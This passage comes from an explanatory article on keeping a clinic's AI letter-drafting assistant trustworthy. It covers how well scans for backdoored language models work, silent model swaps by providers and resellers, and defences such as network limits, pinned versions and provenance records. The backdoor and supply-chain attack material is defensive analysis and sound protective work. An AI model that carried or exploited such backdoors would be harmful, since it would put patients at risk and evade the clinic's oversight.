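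The other illustration, about a clean test result, assumes that 100 of 10,000 models (1%) have a backdoor and that the test never raises a false alarm.

| | Test that catches 10% of backdoors | Test that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models that pass | 90 | 5 |
| Clean models that pass | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Chance that a model that passed has a backdoor | 90 / 9,990 ≈ 0.9% | 5 / 9,905 ≈ 0.05% |

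The weak test lowers the clinic's risk only from 1% to 0.9%, while the strong one cuts it to about a twentieth of its original level. It is hard to know which kind of test the clinic has. Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models, but the models all had the same trigger. Running a weak test twice doesn't help if it misses the same backdoors each time.

False alarms mostly affect how to interpret a failed test. If the strong test also flagged 1% of clean models, it would flag 95 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be false.

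### The same assistant on a closed model

The clinic could instead send its notes to a closed model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over a network. It would no longer have to look after the weights and the server, but it would lose most of the evidence about them.

| Part | Evidence available | What it proves | What stays unknown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The provider's documentation; the model name in each response | What the provider has stated | Training data, weights, backdoors | Accept it for drafts only, and store the name with each letter |
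| Model's stability | The provider's change notices; the clinic's own repeated tests | Whether the answers to those tests have changed | The cause of a change; changes the tests miss | Request a fixed version and repeat the tests daily |
| Gateway or reseller | Lock file; comparison with the developer's own API | Whether the answers look like those of the right model | Occasional substitutions | Buy from the developer if possible |
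| Patients' data | A contract | What the provider has promised | What happens to the notes on its machines | Remove names and addresses first |

The model behind a name can change from one day to the next. On its Gemini API, Google automatically sends requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. On its cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. The error is inconvenient but safer for the clinic, because somebody has to choose and test the replacement.

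Google documents these redirections, but a notice helps only customers who read it in time. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would answer requests for V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash from 14 September. After users objected, DeepSeek kept V4 Pro, though requests for the older V4 Flash still go to V4.1 Flash. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists a similar change for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 1 December. According to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*, Anthropic treats its version names as frozen snapshots and gives 60 days' notice before retiring one. OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna, by contrast, are tiers whose underlying model can change. A frozen name suits the clinic better, although the clinic will have to switch when the provider retires the model.

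The software that runs a model can change even when the model's name is fixed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's coding tool to three changes in its products. The API was unaffected, so customers who had built their own tools on it avoided that problem.

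Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes because some APIs return the probabilities behind the model's choice of each token. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) and asked for one token in reply. The probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests and counted only jumps far outside the usual range. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

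No provider confirmed any of them. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter returned probabilities. But hourly checks would cost only about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

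The method in the 2026 study needs only the model's text output. It uses short prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely. With the randomness setting at zero, a tiny change in the weights can make the model always choose the same word, so the other, which used to appear about half the time, disappears. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A clinic could run such a check daily and repeat its own letter tests when the check detects a change.

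Resellers add another uncertainty, because they may serve a different model from the one they advertise. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking for facts at the edge of its knowledge, where even its wrong answers are repeatable. In its tests, 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms were statistically inconsistent with the model they were supposed to offer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API with an authentic copy on the tester's own machine, so the tester needs the model's weights. For a closed model, the tester has to use the developer's API as the reference. That can expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't show that the developer's own model is sound.

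The model can also differ from one request to the next. When a request for Claude Fable 5 triggers a filter for sensitive content, Anthropic passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to 蕃新聞's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026). Anthropic tells the user about the switch, and the response includes the name of the model that ran. The article also reports calls for each answer to come with a signed hardware statement giving the hash and precision of the model's weights. Until providers offer those statements, the clinic has to trust the name in the response.

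### Limiting the damage

With either model, the clinic should assume that one of its checks will eventually fail. The assistant only needs to read the current patient's notes and save a draft, so it shouldn't be able to send email, change the medical record or read other patients' files. Its server should be able to contact only a short list of addresses. That restriction would probably have kept the LiteLLM malware from sending out the data it collected. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which calls the software makes during testing and treating any others as suspicious. The clinic should therefore look into an unexpected network connection even if the assistant's letters contain no errors.

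Each part should also have its own credentials. If the gateway's key works only for this assistant and has a spending limit, a thief can run up a modest bill but can't reach the training data. The clinic should keep a list of its keys and practise replacing them, because the October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that its staff had missed.

The clinic could also adopt the waiting period that LiteLLM planned for new package versions. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that Dependabot, npm, uv and several other tools added a setting for this in 2025 and 2026. *YUL* (2026) warns that waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer, so the clinic should install urgent security fixes as soon as someone has checked them.

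Waiting before installing new releases is useless if a program fetches the newest version of some component anyway. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep, in which a harmless script named a dependency without fixing its version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious version did not exist yet. The attacker could publish it later, and the script would install it without any change to its own files.

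The clinic should store a working version of the whole assistant (the base model, adapter, prompts, filter settings, lock file and test letters) under separate credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus call for a lock file that covers such a complete set. With a closed model, the clinic can restore its own prompts but not the provider's previous weights, so it would help to keep a second, tested model in reserve.

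Finally, each letter should carry a record of the model, adapter, prompt and settings that produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus write that mainstream serving software doesn't do this yet. Suppose the clinic discovers in March that one version of the adapter sometimes misstates doses. If the records show that this version drafted 212 of the winter's 3,400 letters, staff can check those 212 first and phone the patients affected. Without the records, they have to reread all 3,400. The records should sit where neither the assistant nor its gateway can change them, because the attacker who took over LiteLLM's pipeline in October deleted the logs.
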